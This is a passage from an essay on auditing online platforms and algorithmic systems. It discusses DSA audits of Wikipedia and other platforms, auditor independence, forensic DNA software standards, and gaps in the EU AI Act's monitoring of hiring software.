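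There are good reasons for this limit. Rogers, a lawyer for the Foundation, points out in *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* that volunteers, not the Foundation, set Wikipedia's editorial policies. If auditors judged those policies, the Foundation might feel pressure to overrule volunteers, and a law about risk could end up determining what an encyclopedia contains. Fahy, Trogrlić and van Hoboken (2025), in *Critical legal analysis of the application of European election disinformation regulation*, consider it crucial that the audit did not interfere with the volunteers' own system. They contrast this with the UK's Online Safety Act. The Foundation challenged that Act in court, arguing that some of its duties were incompatible with how Wikipedia works, but the High Court dismissed the claim.

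Volunteers' safety is another concern. In August 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigating manipulation of articles asked the Foundation for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of certain editors. An audit that collected similar information could expose editors to governments or harassers.

But an auditor can measure the results of volunteers' decisions without controlling those decisions or identifying anyone. Wikipedia's edits and deletion debates are already public, and researchers have used them for most of the studies described earlier. If an audit found a gap, the Foundation could publish the results and let volunteers decide what to do, instead of rewriting the notability rule itself.

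The Foundation also makes many relevant decisions itself. It develops the models that score edits, the homepage for newcomers and the tool that suggests links. An auditor could test whether these work equally well for different groups while staying within Holistic AI's scope. The scoring models would be a good place to start, since the Foundation's researchers have already published the models' disparate impact ratios for editors without accounts.

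More testing would cost more. Rogers says that the Foundation probably spends a larger share of its resources on complying with the DSA than any other very large platform does, though he gives no figures. A few well-chosen measurements, repeated each year, might be more useful than a long review of documents and need not cost more.

### What auditors learn by asking and reading

Audits often rely on documents, as Wikipedia's did. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first DSA audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommendations, advertising to children, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. Auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for checking matters other than past financial accounts. The standard offers five main ways to gather evidence. The last column gives examples of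 what each could miss in an audit of Wikipedia's patrolling.

| Technique | What the auditor does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who know the process | Patrollers who do not realise they are harsher on unfamiliar names |
| Inspection | Reads policies, records or samples of code | A neutral rule with unequal effects |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | What patrollers do when nobody is watching |
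| Confirmation | Asks an outside party for evidence | Newcomers who left without complaining |
| Re-performance | Repeats a procedure independently | Harm from a procedure that works as intended |

These techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. Solarova and colleagues argue that the techniques suit platforms less well, because platform software responds to users and changes often. The researchers also found that auditors used inconsistent methods to check the same rules and often lacked technical depth.

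Auditors may also rely on information they should be checking. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. On accounts that had never commented, TikTok explained 34% of the videos by saying the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that many were false.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users. For example, an auditor could create accounts that behave like children's and record which advertisements they receive. This would test a platform's behaviour rather than its stated policies. This method suits personalised feeds but would reveal little about Wikipedia's coverage, because every reader sees the same articles. An auditor of Wikipedia would learn more by comparing matched biographies, or similar edits on either side of a flagging threshold.

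### Meeting a standard without meeting its purpose

More detailed standards might seem to be the answer, but a study of forensic laboratories shows how they can fail. US laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially when a sample contains several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = *P*(DNA evidence | the suspect contributed) ÷ *P*(DNA evidence | an unknown person contributed instead)

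A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if they did not, which is different from the suspect being 1,000 times as likely to be guilty. The court sees only this number, but the laboratory that produces it is a socio-technical system, because the result depends on an analyst's judgement of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

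Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it and establish which kinds of samples it works well enough for. The ASB 018 standard sets requirements for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and examines five published reports. All five could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's goals.

The standard is meant to test the broader system, including people, and to restrict the software's use where tests reveal failures, but the audits mainly measured the software's performance and set no such limits. Suppose a laboratory finds that the software works well for DNA mixtures from up to three people but often makes mistakes with four. The obvious response is to stop using it for four-person mixtures, but under ASB 018 the laboratory could report the errors, set no limit and still comply.

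Jin and colleagues attribute this to the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined and asks laboratories to "address" or "consider" some matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Yet in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. A weak standard can therefore be worse than none if compliance with it leads a judge to trust results that nobody has tested properly.

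The study's sample of five reports is small, and the laboratories may have done more than they wrote down. They were also testing software they wanted to use, so these audits were less independent than those under the DSA. The study also did not show that any particular result used in court was wrong. Even so, a law that told platforms to "consider" unequal treatment, without requiring them to measure it, would encourage the same kind of compliance.

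### The case for auditing governance

Checking procedures still has value. *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, proposes auditing in three layers. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops a system, including its procedures and who is accountable for them. A model audit tests the model, and an application audit examines products built on it. Mökander and colleagues argue that no layer is enough alone and that the results of each should inform the others.

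Governance audits can find a weakness before it harms anyone. They can reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to stop a harmful change or that nobody is assigned to read complaints. They also work where there is no model to test. In Barcelona, analysts kept no record of their search terms, a governance weakness that explained why nobody could trace the gaps in shortlisting.

The main objection is that procedures are easier to check than results, so auditors may check only the procedures. A platform can have a complete anti-harassment policy while women continue to leave because of harassment. In Mökander and Luciano Floridi's year-long case study of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, measuring outcomes was one of the main challenges. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the DSA audits. Platforms have to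 assess risks before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do so, but they did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment.

An audit could avoid this by measuring a result for each procedure it checks. For an anti-harassment policy, the auditor would check whether the policy exists, how quickly moderators handle complaints, and what share of the people who complain later leave. A high share would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that the policy failed, since people leave for many reasons.

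Regulators can also demand more than auditors do. On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk*. Temu had relied on a general analysis of its industry instead of evidence about its own platform. The case concerned product safety, but the same reasoning could apply to a platform that discussed discrimination in general terms without measuring it among its own users.

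### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The case of X, formerly Twitter, shows the risk in this. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give any platform a negative rating for its handling of systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but did not provide the document. It then declined to implement FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year.

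BDO gave no conclusion on duties for which the Commission was already investigating X. It was following guidance from an industry group whose members include BDO and the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. That is a good reason for an auditor to state the limits of its evidence, but a weak reason to give no opinion. As Albert points out, this practice removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed.

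It also makes overall results harder to interpret. Compact reports that negative ratings fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. It describes this as a measurable improvement in compliance. But the published shares of positive, positive-with-comments and negative ratings add up to 100%, so they appear to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Suppose auditors rate 100 duties and find 11 failures. If they withhold their opinion on five of the failures the next year, six of the remaining 95 ratings are negative:

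6 ÷ 95 ≈ 6.3%

The share of negative audit opinions has almost halved. Withheld opinions may explain part of the fall, but there is no evidence that they explain all of it, and some platforms probably did improve. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in the system looking effective. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate.

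The Commission could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on platforms, so that auditors would have less reason to fear losing a client. This would be a better safeguard than requiring platforms to change auditors regularly, which would not solve the problem because X did change auditors. The Commission would need enough staff to run this system well, and it might choose auditors who share its views.

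An independent auditor can do little without access to data. The DSA requires platforms to give auditors all relevant data, but FTI did not receive the document it needed. In July 2025, the Commission adopted rules that let approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. The platforms do not pay these researchers, so they could test what an auditor missed.

### Harms that cross institutions

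Even a well-designed audit usually covers one organisation, while unfairness can arise between several. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades by testing how parts of an aircraft work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, note that aviation regulators expect tests at the level where a fault could occur, including the whole system if necessary. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of what can happen when such testing fails. Boeing had updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

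Davis and colleagues looked for comparable audits of AI. Their search found 4,259 documents, or 2,791 after they removed duplicates and retracted papers. Only 58 of these, about 2%, treated the connections between parts of a system as central to the audit. About 38 of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Seven concerned hiring. The search ended in November 2024 and missed audits that companies kept private, so the true number is higher. Anyone auditing a whole system still has few worked examples to follow.

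Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies are involved. An employer may use hiring software that relies on another company's language model. If the software ranks women lower, the employer may be unable to inspect the model, and the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring. Davis and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not make clear when a company has modified someone else's model enough to take on legal duties of its own.

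The EU's AI Act requires continuing checks on high-risk systems, which include hiring software. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the software performs throughout its life and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The employer must monitor the software in use and report serious problems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

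This monitoring is closer than a yearly review to the continuous checks recommended after the Barcelona audit. However, providers of hiring software can generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The Act applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover Wikipedia's notability rule or an employer's habit of recruiting through acquaintances. It also does not require anyone to follow the same people from a job advertisement to a job offer, so small gaps at different companies could still add up unnoticed.
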